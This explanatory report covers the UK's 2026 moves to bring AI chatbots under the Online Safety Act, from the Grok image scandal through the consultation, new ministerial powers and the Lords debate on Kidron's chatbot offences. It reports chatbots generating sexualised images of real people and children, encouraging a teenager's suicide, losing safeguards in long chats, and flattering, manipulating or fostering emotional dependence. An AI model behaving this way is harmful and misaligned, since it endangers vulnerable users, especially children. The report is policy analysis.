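# Reactions to the UK's 2026 plan to regulate AI chatbots: AI companies, children's charities, civil-liberties groups and opposition politicians

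## What the government announced in February 2026 and which chatbots the law already covered

On 16 February 2026 the UK government announced that it would extend the Online Safety Act to require all AI chatbot providers to protect their users from illegal content. The 2023 Act requires certain online services to protect all users from illegal content and children from harmful content. The government also promised a public consultation on children's lives online, including whether to restrict their use of chatbots.

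An AI chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Many can also produce images, audio or video. Some, such as ChatGPT, are standalone products, and others are part of a larger service such as a social network. The difference matters in British law because Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act with social media and search engines in mind. The Act still covered some chatbots, and the February announcement was about the rest.

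### The Online Safety Act

The Act became law on 26 October 2023. It applies mainly to search services, such as Google and Bing, and to user-to-user services, where people can encounter content that other users post or share. Its illegal content duties have been in force since March 2025, according to *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Woodhouse, 2026). A company must assess the risk of illegal content on its service, take steps to prevent it, and remove any that appears. For "priority offences", which include terrorism and child sexual exploitation, it must act without waiting for complaints. If children are likely to use the service, the company must also keep them away from harmful material, such as content that encourages self-harm or eating disorders.

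Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, enforces the Act. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, or advertisers and payment companies to withdraw from it. Ofcom listed these penalties in its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the public page for the case that made chatbots a top political issue.

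### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2026, people could use it through an account on X, Musk's social media platform, or through a separate Grok service. Early that month, reports spread that X users were getting the Grok account to make sexualised images of real people and then sharing them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a UK organisation that works against child sexual abuse material online, said the chatbot had produced such images of children as well as adults, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026).

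Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and a week later opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed the risk of this imagery spreading on its platform and had taken it down quickly. X said on 15 January that it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom welcomed this but kept the investigation open.

In a statement of 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the separate Grok service, because the Act regulates what users can encounter from one another. Other users could see a picture that Grok made on X, but one made in a private session on the separate service, without searching the internet, went only to the person who had asked for it. That person might well be committing a crime. Possessing an intimate image of a child was already illegal, whether or not a computer had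 made it, and from 6 February it also became illegal to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. These offences did not give Ofcom any power over the company that supplied the tool.

Regulators still had two ways to pursue xAI. Ofcom was considering whether to investigate xAI's compliance with the rules on pornography, which require age checks. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation on the same day into how X and xAI had used people's personal data.

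According to a Westminster Brief transcript, a minister had already told MPs in November 2025 that the Online Safety Act covered "some chatbots", namely those with live search or user-to-user engagement. The minister added that the Secretary of State had commissioned work on possible gaps. The controversy over Grok later led the prime minister to promise action on them.

### When a chatbot already fell under the Act

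Whether the Act applied to a chatbot depended on what the chatbot could do, not on how intelligent or popular it was.

The Online Safety Act 2023 defines a service as user-to-user if one user may encounter content that another user generates, uploads or shares on it. A chatbot inside a social network can meet this definition. So can a site where people design their own chatbot characters and publish them for others to talk to, as Ofcom said in an open letter in November 2024.

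Even without sharing, a chatbot counts as a search service if it looks through several websites or databases to answer a question. This meant the law already covered many well-known products. Rei-Anderson (2026), a lecturer in law and technology at Edinburgh Napier University, pointed out in *Grokking the Online Safety Act* that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity have all been able to search the web for some time.

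A chatbot that can generate pornography must use "highly effective" age checks to keep children out, even if it has no search or sharing functions. The Act imposes few other duties on such a service.

The Act did not cover chatbots with none of these features, such as a companion app that answers one person at a time, in private, using only its own model.

There is a further complication, and it is easy to miss. A chatbot can be in scope while much of what it produces is not. Ofcom said so plainly in its February statement, and the position it described comes to roughly this:

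| What the chatbot does | Was the service covered? | What the duties reached |
|---|---|---|
| Makes content that other users can see | Yes, as a user-to-user service | The content that others can encounter |
| Searches the web to answer | Yes, as a search service | What users encounter in or through search results |
| Generates pornography, without search or sharing | Yes, under the pornography rules | Children's access, through age checks |
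| Answers one user from its own model, with no pornography | No | Nothing |

Rei-Anderson thought the Act might cover even less. It defines search results as content presented in response to a request "made by the user", and when a chatbot starts a search on its own, it is unclear whether the user has made such a request. Ofcom's 2024 letter had treated anything produced by a user-made chatbot character as user-generated content. Rei-Anderson doubted this too, because other users won't come across a reply in a private chat.

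Rei-Anderson therefore argued more broadly that the word "loophole" understates the problem. The Act is about the spread of content. Its risk assessments, for example, must consider how "easily, quickly and widely" content may travel across a service, which is an odd thing to assess for a conversation between one person and a machine. Adding chatbots to the list of regulated services would therefore achieve little, and a strict reading of the duties could push companies into monitoring private conversations. Rei-Anderson suggested that data protection law might address some of the problem instead.

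In July 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is responsible for the Act, published its response to the consultation. *Growing up in the online world: government response* (2026) said that most of the chatbots children use most were already within scope and already had to act on illegal content and on content harmful to children. It gave no names or count to support this, but the claim is plausible because many of the big products search the web. It means that the February commitment would change least, in terms of scope, for the chatbots with the most child users. Ofcom's February account was less reassuring, because even if a search-enabled chatbot is a regulated service, a picture or a piece of advice that it generates without searching may still fall outside the duties.

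### The February plan

The government published the plan in a press release, *PM: "No platform gets a free pass"* (2026), before a speech by Keir Starmer, then prime minister. Some of its promises were much firmer than others.

The government made a firm commitment to illegal content rules for chatbots. It said it would "force all AI chatbot providers to abide by illegal content duties" and that those who did not would face the consequences of breaking the law. It listed no exceptions and did not propose consulting the public on whether to impose the duties. It was equally definite about a measure to preserve a child's online data after the child's death.

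On most of the rest it promised only to consult. This group included:

- restrictions on children's use of AI chatbots
- a minimum age for social media, and limits on features such as infinite scrolling
- age limits or other restrictions on children's use of VPNs (virtual private networks, tools that encrypt a user's connection and can hide their location) where these undermine safety protections
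- a change to the age at which children can consent to the use of their personal data

The government promised to take new powers in advance so that it could act on the results within months, instead of waiting years for another Act of Parliament.

Even the firm commitment gave chatbot providers no new duties on 16 February, although the government's press release referred to "immediate action" and to closing loopholes "today". In the release's notes for journalists, the government explained that it would amend the Crime and Policing Bill, then before Parliament, to let ministers require chatbots outside the Act to protect users from illegal content. Providers would not acquire new duties on the day the bill became law, because ministers would still have to use that power to impose them.

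The government was franker about this two weeks later in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), which explains to Parliament why ministers want the power. It described the power as discretionary, to be used after consultation "if the evidence supports this course of action". Ministers could not put detailed duties into the bill because they did not yet have evidence about which duties would work. According to the memorandum, chatbots need more tailored rules because they function differently from search engines and social media. That concedes part of Rei-Anderson's case, published three days earlier.

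### The consultation

The consultation, "Growing up in the online world", ran from 2 March to 26 May 2026. Anyone could respond, and more than 116,000 people did. There were separate versions for young people and for parents. The UK government's *Landmark consultation seeks views on major measures to protect children* presented it mainly as a debate about social media that also covered chatbots, gaming and overnight curfews.

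The main version of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's consultation document, *Growing up in the online world* (2026), included five questions about chatbots. It asked what benefits chatbots have for children and which of their features carry the most risk. The options included flattering language, the imitation of friendship or romance, memory of earlier conversations, and false answers. It then asked whether chatbots should have a minimum age, age limits on certain features only, both, or neither, and what the effects would be. These questions go well beyond illegal content. For instance, the department was worried about emotional dependence, which a chatbot can encourage without producing anything illegal.

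Any age limit requires a way to check or estimate users' ages, known as age assurance. Methods range from checking identity documents to estimating age from a photograph of the face. Under the Act, ticking a box or typing in a date of birth does not count. The department acknowledged that adults might also have to prove their age and lose some privacy by doing so, and that the technology is less reliable at distinguishing a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old than a child from an adult.

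The consultation also covered VPNs, because a user who appears to be in another country may avoid a British age check. About 650,000 people in the UK used VPNs daily before age checks for pornography became mandatory in July 2025. That number peaked at over 1.4 million in August. The department could not tell how many of these users were children, but said early evidence did not suggest that children had caused the peak.

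### The two powers Parliament passed

Two Acts received Royal Assent, the final step in making a law, on 29 April 2026. Each added a new section to the Online Safety Act. Osborne Clarke (2026), a law firm, described the changes as "new duties, criminal offences and government powers", but the powers matter most for chatbots in general.

Both sections work through secondary legislation, rules that a minister makes under a power in an Act. Parliament can approve or reject such rules but cannot normally amend them. Here, ministers must first put a draft before Parliament, and the rules take effect only if both Houses vote for them.

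Section 216A, which comes from the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, allows the Secretary of State to amend almost any provision of the Online Safety Act to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from people using AI services to commit priority offences. A power that lets ministers change an Act of Parliament through secondary legislation is known as a Henry VIII power, and the government referred to the "Henry VIII nature" of section 216A in its memorandum.

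The section also covers any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is a small part of the service, so it reaches image generators and AI features inside other products as well as chatbots. Ministers can apply the existing illegal content duties to these services or write similar ones, change the Act's definitions, and include companies based abroad. These powers are probably enough to meet Rei-Anderson's objection that the old categories do not fit, but they leave ministers to decide how. Ministers can also exempt whole kinds of AI service, which is in tension with the promise to cover "all" providers.

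Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026), a law firm's guide, warned companies of penalties of up to 10% of global revenue. A company whose chatbot was outside the Act faces these penalties only once regulations give Ofcom enforcement powers over that chatbot.

Stephenson Harwood also observed that the section covers only illegal content, and gave replies that encourage suicide or self-harm as an example of what it misses. That example is doubtful, and emotional dependence is a better one, because the government had already announced that it was making content that promotes suicide and self-harm a priority offence.

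Section 214A, from the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026*, can deal with that sort of harm by letting the Secretary of State require internet services to keep out children up to a certain age or restrict what they can do there. Regulations can apply to a whole service or one feature, and can limit the hours when children use it or their total time on it. The section does not mention chatbots, but the term "internet services" is broad enough to include them. Ministers can let Ofcom enforce these rules with the same fines.

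Section 216A, on illegal content, also places a weaker obligation on the government than section 214A, although in the February press release the promise on illegal content was the one that sounded unconditional. Ministers *may* use section 216A, and its only deadline is for a progress report to Parliament by 31 December 2026, which they can skip if they lay draft regulations before then. Under section 214A they *must* make whatever rules they consider appropriate following the consultation, and they must have regard to the responses. They had three months to publish a progress statement with a timeline, and the first draft regulations must follow within a year of that statement. If they miss that deadline, they must explain why and then lay the regulations within six months of the explanation. However, the first regulations need not concern chatbots, and the government chose to begin with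 social media.

Some peers wanted the Act itself to include duties and criminal offences for unsafe chatbots, instead of waiting for regulations. The statutory deadlines at least bind whoever is Secretary of State, which became relevant when Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister later in 2026.

### Timeline, January to December 2026

- **5 January:** Ofcom contacts X about the Grok images. It opens a formal investigation on 12 January.
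- **3 February:** Ofcom explains why it cannot investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service.
- **16 February:** Starmer announces the plan for chatbots and the consultation.
- **2 March:** The consultation opens.
- **29 April:** The two Acts containing sections 216A and 214A become law.
- **26 May:** The consultation closes.
- **15 June:** The government announces a social media ban for under-16s and a ban on sexualised chatbots for under-18s.
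- **15 July:** It publishes the second part of its response, a date that Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced further child online safety measures* (2026) records. Chatbots will have to introduce regular breaks for under-18s.
- **14 October:** Ofcom narrows its investigation of X to illegal content. X has by then fixed a fault that let some unverified accounts reach pornography, and the case remains open.
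- **24 November:** Ofcom publishes research in which eight in ten UK children use AI chatbots, against two thirds of adults, under the title *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026).
- **30 November:** Burnham, now prime minister, calls for an international agreement that humans must keep control of AI, in a statement from the Prime Minister's Office headed *We need to draw a line in the sand*.
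- **31 December:** The deadline for the progress report on section 216A. The government also intends to lay its first regulations under section 214A, on social media, by the end of the year.

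## Statements made in the first week

The earliest reactions to the February plan were short quotations based on little detail. The UK government's press release, published on Sunday 15 February, the day before Starmer's speech, promised an amendment on chatbots but did not give its wording. The Liberal Democrats sent out their response under an embargo until 10.30 that night, so they had probably written it from an advance briefing. These statements are good evidence of what an organisation wanted the public to hear first, but weaker evidence of what it thought about chatbots, because most of them covered a whole package of measures in a few sentences.

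The government's release included statements from the NSPCC, a children's charity that runs the Childline helpline, and the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity that Molly Russell's family set up after she died at 14. Both supported the plan, although the foundation wanted more. In the release, the government also said that ministers were already engaging with "civil society groups". In Open Rights Group's *Online harms*, a manager at the digital rights organisation said the government "has not spoken to civil liberties groups about these proposals". Both claims may be true, since civil society groups include children's charities. On 16 February, Big Brother Watch (2026), a privacy group, responded only to the proposal on VPNs.

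PC Gamer's *'No platform gets a free pass'* (2026) wrongly attributes the Molly Rose Foundation's words to Chris Sherwood, the NSPCC's chief executive, giving the impression that the NSPCC demanded a new Online Safety Act. Sherwood's statement in the government's release contains no such demand, and the article omits what he did say about a social media ban.

### What children's organisations said about chatbots

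The children's organisations that commented on the chatbot measure welcomed it but differed on how much a rule about illegal content would achieve.

5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, had the clearest reservation. Its head of UK affairs, Colette Collins-Walsh, said chatbots were "already causing serious harm to young people" and found it reassuring that the government was closing the loophole. But in *UK Government takes aim at manipulative digital design practices*, the charity added that the protections "must go further" and address harms to children more broadly. It has long argued that harmful design, as well as harmful content, causes much of the danger children face online. This applies strongly to companion chatbots, which companies design to act as a friend, partner or confidant, because a child can come to depend on one without seeing any illegal content.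 5Rights hoped to see the commitments in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws. Its honorary president, Baroness Kidron, raised the issue of unsafe chatbots in the House of Lords the following month.

SWGfL, an online safety charity that works with schools, stayed closer to the government's reasoning. In *No platform gets a free pass*, SWGfL's head of online safety policy, Charlotte Aynsley, pointed to the sexual imagery and child abuse material that chatbots had already produced. Illegal content duties are best suited to that kind of harm.

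Dame Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, was pleased that the prime minister was working to close loopholes, and listed chatbots, VPNs and infinite scrolling. Of the measures on these three, the government had firmly committed only to the rule on illegal content from chatbots. She also complained that technology companies could "mark their own homework". She wanted the changes to reflect what children had told her about safety by design, the principle that a provider must find and reduce a product's risks before releasing it.

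Andy Burrows, chief executive of the Molly Rose Foundation, called the plan a "welcome downpayment". He said families could see improvements within months, including action against "high-risk" chatbots, but that Starmer should now commit to a new Online Safety Act with stronger regulation. The foundation explained why in a roadmap that month, which described the existing Act as a crucial part of the solution but said its implementation had "fallen badly short" and that the regime Ofcom oversees does not tackle the business models behind the harm (Molly Rose Foundation, 2026). The roadmap also reported that, among people who supported new legislation, 84% wanted it that year. It makes Burrows's welcome look more guarded, because the government proposed to put more companies under a system that his charity considered too weak.

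Other online safety campaigners, unnamed in The Independent's *Starmer pledges to act in ‘months not years’ to protect children* (2026), said the government should instead regulate technology firms as it does banks and hold senior managers accountable for the safety of their products.

In *Government must stand up to big tech*, the NSPCC asked the government to make social media platforms, devices and "AI tools" safe for children by compelling companies to use technology that stops people from creating, sharing or viewing illegal images. Ofcom had said it could not investigate the creation of images on the separate Grok service. The charity also reported that Childline had delivered over 3,300 counselling sessions about online problems in the previous year. These covered grooming, sexual extortion and bullying as well as inappropriate chatbots, so the total does not show how common the chatbot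 cases were.

### The Samaritans' policy brief

Most of these statements were about children, but the rule on illegal content would protect everyone. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told Times Radio that it would apply "for anyone, adults too", according to The Independent. Samaritans, a suicide prevention charity, gave the most attention to adults.

Samaritans called the announcement "a positive first step" but said it would have the necessary impact only if Ofcom took urgent and targeted action. The charity was pleased that the government had "listened to our calls", and it mentioned a policy brief it had shared with the government the week before.

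The timing does not prove that the Samaritans' brief influenced the plan. Kendall had told a Commons committee on 3 December 2025 that, as she understood her officials' work, the Act did not cover all chatbots, and that she would legislate if necessary. The brief quotes her. The Children's Commissioner, 5Rights and the NSPCC also presented the plan as a response to what they had been asking for. The effect of any one campaign is hard to separate from that of the others or of the Grok images.

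Samaritans' brief, *AI Chatbots* (2026), is much more detailed than the statement. Samaritans wanted the government to explain urgently which chatbots the Act did not cover, and why. It then wanted the government to extend the Act to all chatbots, including standalone, character-based and companion ones, whether or not they worked like a search engine or a user-to-user service.

Samaritans also called on Ofcom to publish guidance on how the Act applies to chatbots, including what the regulator expects companies to do about suicide and self-harm content. It wanted Ofcom's taskforce on "small but risky" services to act on dangerous chatbots, because it had seen little concrete action against smaller platforms. It also wanted Ofcom to watch for emotional dependence, and for harm to users' mental health when a company suddenly withdraws a chatbot.

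Another demand, from Samaritans, was unrelated to online safety law. The charity believed that long waits for NHS care were pushing people towards chatbots, and asked health and technology departments to work together on the problem. The brief quotes a member of its panel of people with lived experience, who said therapy was expensive and NHS waiting lists "very long". Panel members gave other reasons for using chatbots: they are always available, feel private and seem less judgmental. The brief also cites a Mental Health UK finding that 37% of adults had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing, though this figure doesn't measure how much of that use is due to waiting lists.

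Samaritans warned that safeguards can weaken during long conversations, so a chatbot may eventually give information about suicide methods or encourage self-harm. It cited research in which common chatbots handled very low and very high suicide risk better than the levels in between. This is worrying because a person at intermediate risk may not say anything that triggers a crisis response.

Samaritans made the most far-reaching proposal. It said that emotionally responsive companion chatbots "should not be accessible to minors". For users of any age, it wanted to limit simulated relationships to practising particular skills, such as communication, and to rule out simulated friendship, romance or therapy. That would end companion chatbots in their usual form for adults too, and goes far beyond anything in the February plan. Yet the same brief warned that suddenly removing a chatbot could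 cause large-scale psychological harm to people attached to it, and Samaritans did not explain how companies should withdraw these products safely.

In its brief, Samaritans wrote that chatbot platforms already under the Act must prevent the "generation or dissemination" of illegal material, but Ofcom had interpreted the duties more narrowly in its statement of 3 February. If Ofcom was right, bringing every chatbot under the Act would not achieve the charity's aim unless the government also broadened the duties.

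Samaritans has advised a range of platforms on their chatbots and AI tools, and in 2025 it brought technology companies, academics and charities together to discuss the risks.

### The social media ban and the opposition parties

Much of the week's argument was about a social media ban for under-16s, and the NSPCC presented action on AI as part of an alternative to a ban. Sherwood said the proposals largely matched what the charity had been pressing for: enforcement of age limits, an end to addictive design, and stronger action from platforms, devices and AI tools. "Delivered swiftly", he said, these measures would protect children far better than a blanket ban. Speed was important because the government had promised only to consult on most of the package. On its website, the charity said a ban would be "better than nothing" if the government failed to act. SWGfL also opposed a blanket ban,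 which it thought could create an "illusion of safety".

Ellen Roome welcomed another part of the plan, the government's promise on preserving children's data after death. She had campaigned for companies to preserve this data. Her son Jools died in 2022 at the age of 14, and she believes he was attempting an online challenge, but she has never been able to get the data to prove it. After welcoming the promise, she said the next task was to "stop the harm happening in the first place", according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline.

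The Conservatives criticised the government for not banning social media for under-16s. In Nation.Cymru's *No online platform gets ‘free pass’ when it comes to child safety* (2026), Laura Trott, the shadow education secretary, called the announcement "more smoke and mirrors". Lord Nash, a Conservative former minister, called the consultation "delay dressed up as process" and wanted MPs to accept a Lords amendment that would raise the age limit to 16 for the most harmful platforms. Becky Foljambe, founder of Health Professionals for Safer Screens, told ministers to "stop talking and act", according to a Sky News report in Coast FM's *'No platform gets a free pass,' says PM* (2026).

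Munira Wilson, the Liberal Democrats' education spokesperson, said the government "continues to kick the can down the road", according to the party's *Online child safety consultation* (2026). PYMNTS's *British Government Vows Changes to Toughen Children’s Online Safety Laws* (2026) quotes the phrase as "kicking the can down the road". She asked for a firm timeline, a real say for Parliament, and film-style age ratings for social media.

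Neither party mentioned chatbots in these statements. Their complaint about delay fits the consultation better than the rule on illegal content, which the government had committed to imposing. Even so, the Guardian reported that people had known about the chatbot loophole for more than two years (Booth, 2026). Wilson's point about Parliament applies to chatbots more directly, because ministers planned to regulate them through secondary legislation, which MPs cannot normally amend.

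The reports by Nation.Cymru, Sky News and the BBC did not quote anyone from Reform UK, the Greens, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) or Internet Matters, a charity that advises parents. The IWF, which had reported Grok images of children in January, commented on age limits for chatbots in its response to the consultation (IWF, 2026).

In the table below, the last three rows summarise statements that did not mention chatbots.

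| Group | What it welcomed | What it objected to | What it asked for next |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPCC | The promise of quick action, including on AI tools | The status quo; a blanket ban as the preferred answer | Age-limit enforcement, less addictive design, technology to stop illegal images |
| Molly Rose Foundation | Action against high-risk chatbots | Weak implementation of the existing Act | A new Online Safety Act |
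| Samaritans | Bringing chatbots into the Act | Gaps in regulation; little action on smaller platforms | Urgent action and guidance from Ofcom; no companion chatbots for minors |
| 5Rights Foundation | Closing the chatbot loophole | Protection limited to illegal content | Rules on broader harms to children; effective enforcement |
| Children’s Commissioner | Work on chatbots, VPNs and scrolling | Companies marking their own homework | Changes that reflect children's views |
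| SWGfL | Illegal content duties for chatbots | A blanket social media ban | A stronger Act; accountability for design |
| Ellen Roome | Preservation of a dead child's data | No specific objection | Action to prevent harm in the first place |
| Conservatives | Data preservation (Lord Nash) | Delay on a social media ban | A minimum age of 16 |
| Liberal Democrats | Nothing specific | Delay and limited scrutiny | A firm timeline; film-style age ratings |

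### Whether chatbots fit the Act's rules

Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, raised a practical problem that the charities and parties had not. In the law firm's *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*, he said that the Act's rules were "designed specifically for social media and search services". The government would therefore probably need to create tailored rules for chatbots. Under the duty to remove illegal content, for example, a social network can take down a post before more people see it, but a chatbot's private reply has already reached its only reader. Rei-Anderson made a related argument later in the month, and the government soon accepted that chatbots needed more tailored rules.

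Fava was not enthusiastic about adding AI chatbots to the Online Safety Act, which already applies to at least 100,000 services, by the government's estimate, and which Fava considered very complex. Fava thought laws that instead set objectives and let companies work out how to meet them would be quicker to pass and less likely to fall behind the technology, but still wanted thorough research and consultation first.

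That approach would give companies more freedom and leave Ofcom to judge whether each had done enough. Samaritans and the Molly Rose Foundation already had doubts about how Ofcom was enforcing the Act, so they would probably have wanted much firmer enforcement before accepting the approach.

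## The parliamentary record: the dispute over criminal offences for unsafe chatbots

Fava, the Pinsent Masons lawyer, wanted thorough research before Parliament wrote new rules for chatbots, but a group of peers wanted to create criminal offences at once. On 18 March 2026 they persuaded the House of Lords to vote to make it a crime to supply certain unsafe chatbots, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The House of Commons rejected the proposal on 14 April, and two days later the Lords voted to drop it by a margin of six votes.

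Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher (a member of the Lords who belongs to no party), led the effort, which she had started before the Grok images appeared. *All 9 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026*, Parallel Parliament's collection of her speeches from Hansard, the official record of debates, shows that in October 2025 she told the Lords she would try to use the Crime and Policing Bill against chatbots that suggest or facilitate illegal activity.

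One of Kidron's early amendments was much narrower than the later offences. It would have required online services, including generative AI, to assess the risk that people could use them to make child sexual abuse images. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records that a version of it failed by 145 votes to 121 on 2 March, with only 11 Conservatives in favour. By the next debate, on 18 March, the government had put forward the clause that became section 216A, and Kidron had replaced her amendment with a far broader one.

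### What the Kidron amendments would have made a crime

The full text is in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, a list of motions for the Lords debate of 16 April. Kidron defined an AI chatbot as a generative AI system that can produce "text, images and other content" from its training data and is designed to respond like a human or hold human-like conversations.

One clause created an offence of making, supplying or otherwise making available a chatbot that promotes terrorism or real-world violence, or suggests tactics or targets for it. The offence also covered content that threatens national security or encourages activity that threatens public safety.

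A longer clause covered everything that counts as illegal content under the Online Safety Act. For users under 18 it also covered:

- content that the Act treats as harmful to children, such as encouragement to self-harm
- a chatbot that imitates a person in a way likely to mislead a child into thinking it is human
- exploitative design that keeps a child talking, whether or not the company intended that effect
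- content that is bad for equal treatment or for privacy

Both clauses also punished companies that failed to assess or reduce these risks. Under the terrorism clause, a company that found a risk had to deal with it before releasing the chatbot to the public. The longer clause described the assessment in more detail. A company had to test its product, including by red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), consider the underlying model and data, write up its findings in plain language, and update them whenever it changed the chatbot.

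Makers of companion chatbots also had to assess addictive design, flattery and emotional manipulation, set limits on emotional intimacy, and make the chatbot encourage contact with other people from time to time. They could not design it to seem permanent or irreplaceable. These rules might have applied to many general chatbots too, because Kidron's definition of a companion chatbot included chatbots that people *can* use for a personal connection.

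Under the longer clause, a chatbot would also have to send people who asked about suicide or self-harm to Samaritans or another qualified service, and people who asked about an election to the Electoral Commission. If it could produce the kinds of content that the Act treats as most harmful to children, such as pornography, it would need highly effective age assurance.

The maximum penalty for either set of offences was five years in prison, a fine, or both. A director or manager could be guilty as well as the company, but only if the offence happened with that person's "consent or connivance", so carelessness was not enough. Lord Clement-Jones, speaking for the Liberal Democrats in the Lords, made this liability sound broader when he described the amendments as "holding senior tech executives personally liable".

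The main offences did not require the prosecution to show that a company knew about the content or wanted it. Read literally, the offences could apply to a single bad answer among millions. A company had a defence if it could prove that it had taken reasonable steps, including a written risk assessment, and had given users an accessible way to report bad content. Separate defences covered testing, the prevention or investigation of crime, and Ofcom's own work.

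Finally, Kidron proposed a right not to suffer serious harm from this content. If a chatbot infringed that right, or was about to, the person affected could ask a court to order the provider to act.

The drafting had problems. One line would have required companion chatbots to include language suggesting that the relationship should exclude others, surely the opposite of what Kidron meant. Other lines referred to "regulated" chatbots without defining them. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister who handled the bill in the Lords, later called the offences "legally uncertain", and on these points he was right. But Kidron had told peers she would work with both sides of the House to perfect the text over the following weeks.

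### Kidron's objections to the government's clause

In her speech of 18 March, Kidron attacked the government's clause as much as she defended her own (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*).

She complained that the clause did not define a chatbot and applied to any internet service that could generate AI content. Officials had told her they intended to narrow this later in regulations, and could not guarantee that the final rules would cover generative AI or search. She said the clause "creates powers but offers no promise of protection".

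When the bill reached the Commons, Sarah Jones, another Home Office minister, presented the same breadth as an advantage. She said the Kidron amendments would miss image generators that make non-consensual pictures of women, and chatbot toys such as Gabbo (Parallel Parliament). She was probably right about image generators, because a tool that turns a written request into a picture need not imitate a human or hold a conversation. Her example of toys is less convincing, because a toy that chats with a child through generative AI seems to fit Kidron's definition, unless a court decided that a chatbot must produce images as well as words.

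Kidron next objected that the clause dealt only with illegal content, so it would not cover a chatbot that controls or manipulates a child by legal means. 5Rights had expressed the same reservation in February. Clement-Jones shared it, and spoke of bots that make users feel guilty for trying to end a conversation.

Dame Caroline Dinenage, a Conservative MP, extended the point in the Commons by arguing for safety by design. She told Jones that the government's approach was "too narrow" because it concentrated on taking down illegal content, when companies should prevent harm in the first place. Nobody, she said, waits for a plane to crash before thinking about its safety features. Jones agreed that companies should design out addictive and manipulative features, but said the difficulty lay in "what we do and how we do it". She then returned to the progress report and the advantages of regulation,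 without answering Dinenage's question about harmful design that is legal. The government was asking the public about such features in its consultation, which still had six weeks to run.

Kidron also said that a family had nowhere to turn when a chatbot harmed a child. Ofcom does not have to take up a complaint from one family, and the police do not regard a chatbot as a person, so they have nobody to investigate. Ministers said little about this. In his speeches on chatbots on 16 April, Hanson offered parents no way to complain, and Kidron pointed out the omission again before the vote.

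Kidron argued that the government was adding duties to an enforcement system that was already slow and weak. She said that civil penalties under the Online Safety Act had so far produced a single fine, of £55,000. Hanson replied that the government's clause would put chatbots within reach of Ofcom's "considerable enforcement toolkit". His better argument was that many of the riskiest services are based abroad, and that the Act applies to them, while a British criminal offence would in practice be much less effective.

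That reply is strong but incomplete. Kidron had considered blocking. If a company already regulated under the Act committed one of her proposed offences, Ofcom could ask a court to disrupt its business in the UK, and had to consider doing so quickly if someone's life was at risk. But this power did not cover companies outside the Act. Against a foreign companion app with no search or sharing functions, the British authorities would have had a criminal offence and perhaps a court order, both hard to enforce abroad. The February plan was supposed to close the gap that left out those apps.

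The last objection was constitutional. Kidron said the clause gave "one person in one department" the power to change what Parliament had debated for years. Her claim that Parliament would have no oversight was overstated, because both Houses must approve the regulations. Hanson reminded peers that they could reject the government's proposals.

Lord Russell of Liverpool, a crossbencher who had served on the committee that examines secondary legislation, explained why that was not much comfort. In a speech republished by Parallel Parliament, he called the quality of much of this legislation "lamentable". He said departments often sent Parliament rules with no useful explanation or impact assessment, and that none of the recent rules under the Online Safety Act had particularly impressed him. He also noted, with some amusement, that the Conservatives had created plenty of Henry VIII powers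 in office and had only recently begun to object to them.

In April Hanson made a concession, promising to show draft regulations to the relevant committees in both Houses, opposition spokespeople and Kidron before formally presenting them to Parliament. They could suggest changes while changes were still possible, but the government did not have to accept any.

### The evidence that peers used

Peers relied mainly on individual cases. On 5 March, Megan Garcia and her husband had come to Parliament to talk about her son, Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide in the United States. Kidron told the Lords that a chatbot had coerced and bullied him and finally encouraged him to kill himself. The service, Character.AI, had since closed to under-18s, but she said many others had no such limit. Clement-Jones also mentioned Adam Raine, another American. Both families were suing on the basis that a badly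 designed chatbot is a defective product, an approach that needs no new criminal offence.

Some of the evidence was weaker. Kidron read out an unverified Reddit post in which a parent claimed that Alexa+, Amazon's AI assistant, had interrupted a small child's story to ask what she was wearing. The post helps to explain why Kidron worried about chatbots in household devices, which can reach a child who has never opened an app. She also cited tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group whose reports had prompted the terrorism clause.

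The Bishop of Oxford thought Parliament could act without waiting for better evidence. In Church in Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), he defended the amendments as an application of the precautionary principle, the idea that the maker of a new technology should show it is safe before releasing it. He said nobody would sell a car or even a washing machine that was likely to injure its owner, yet companies released chatbots for young children to use in private. The comparison supports safety testing in general, but it does not help much in choosing between the two proposals, because regulators can require tests too.

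### The problem of intent

Rules about illegal content are weaker when a machine produces the content, because many offences require a particular state of mind (*mens rea*). The offence of encouraging serious self-harm, for example, requires an intention to encourage it. It is much harder to say who had that intention when a chatbot produces the message than when a person deliberately sends it.

Clement-Jones raised this on 18 March. A bot "does not intend harm", he said, "but it can be designed to cause it".

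Under section 192 of the Online Safety Act, a company judging whether a bot's content is illegal must already consider the state of mind of the person who may be assumed to control the bot. That rule works for a fraudster who runs a thousand fake accounts, but it works badly for a chatbot whose makers did not want or foresee a particular reply.

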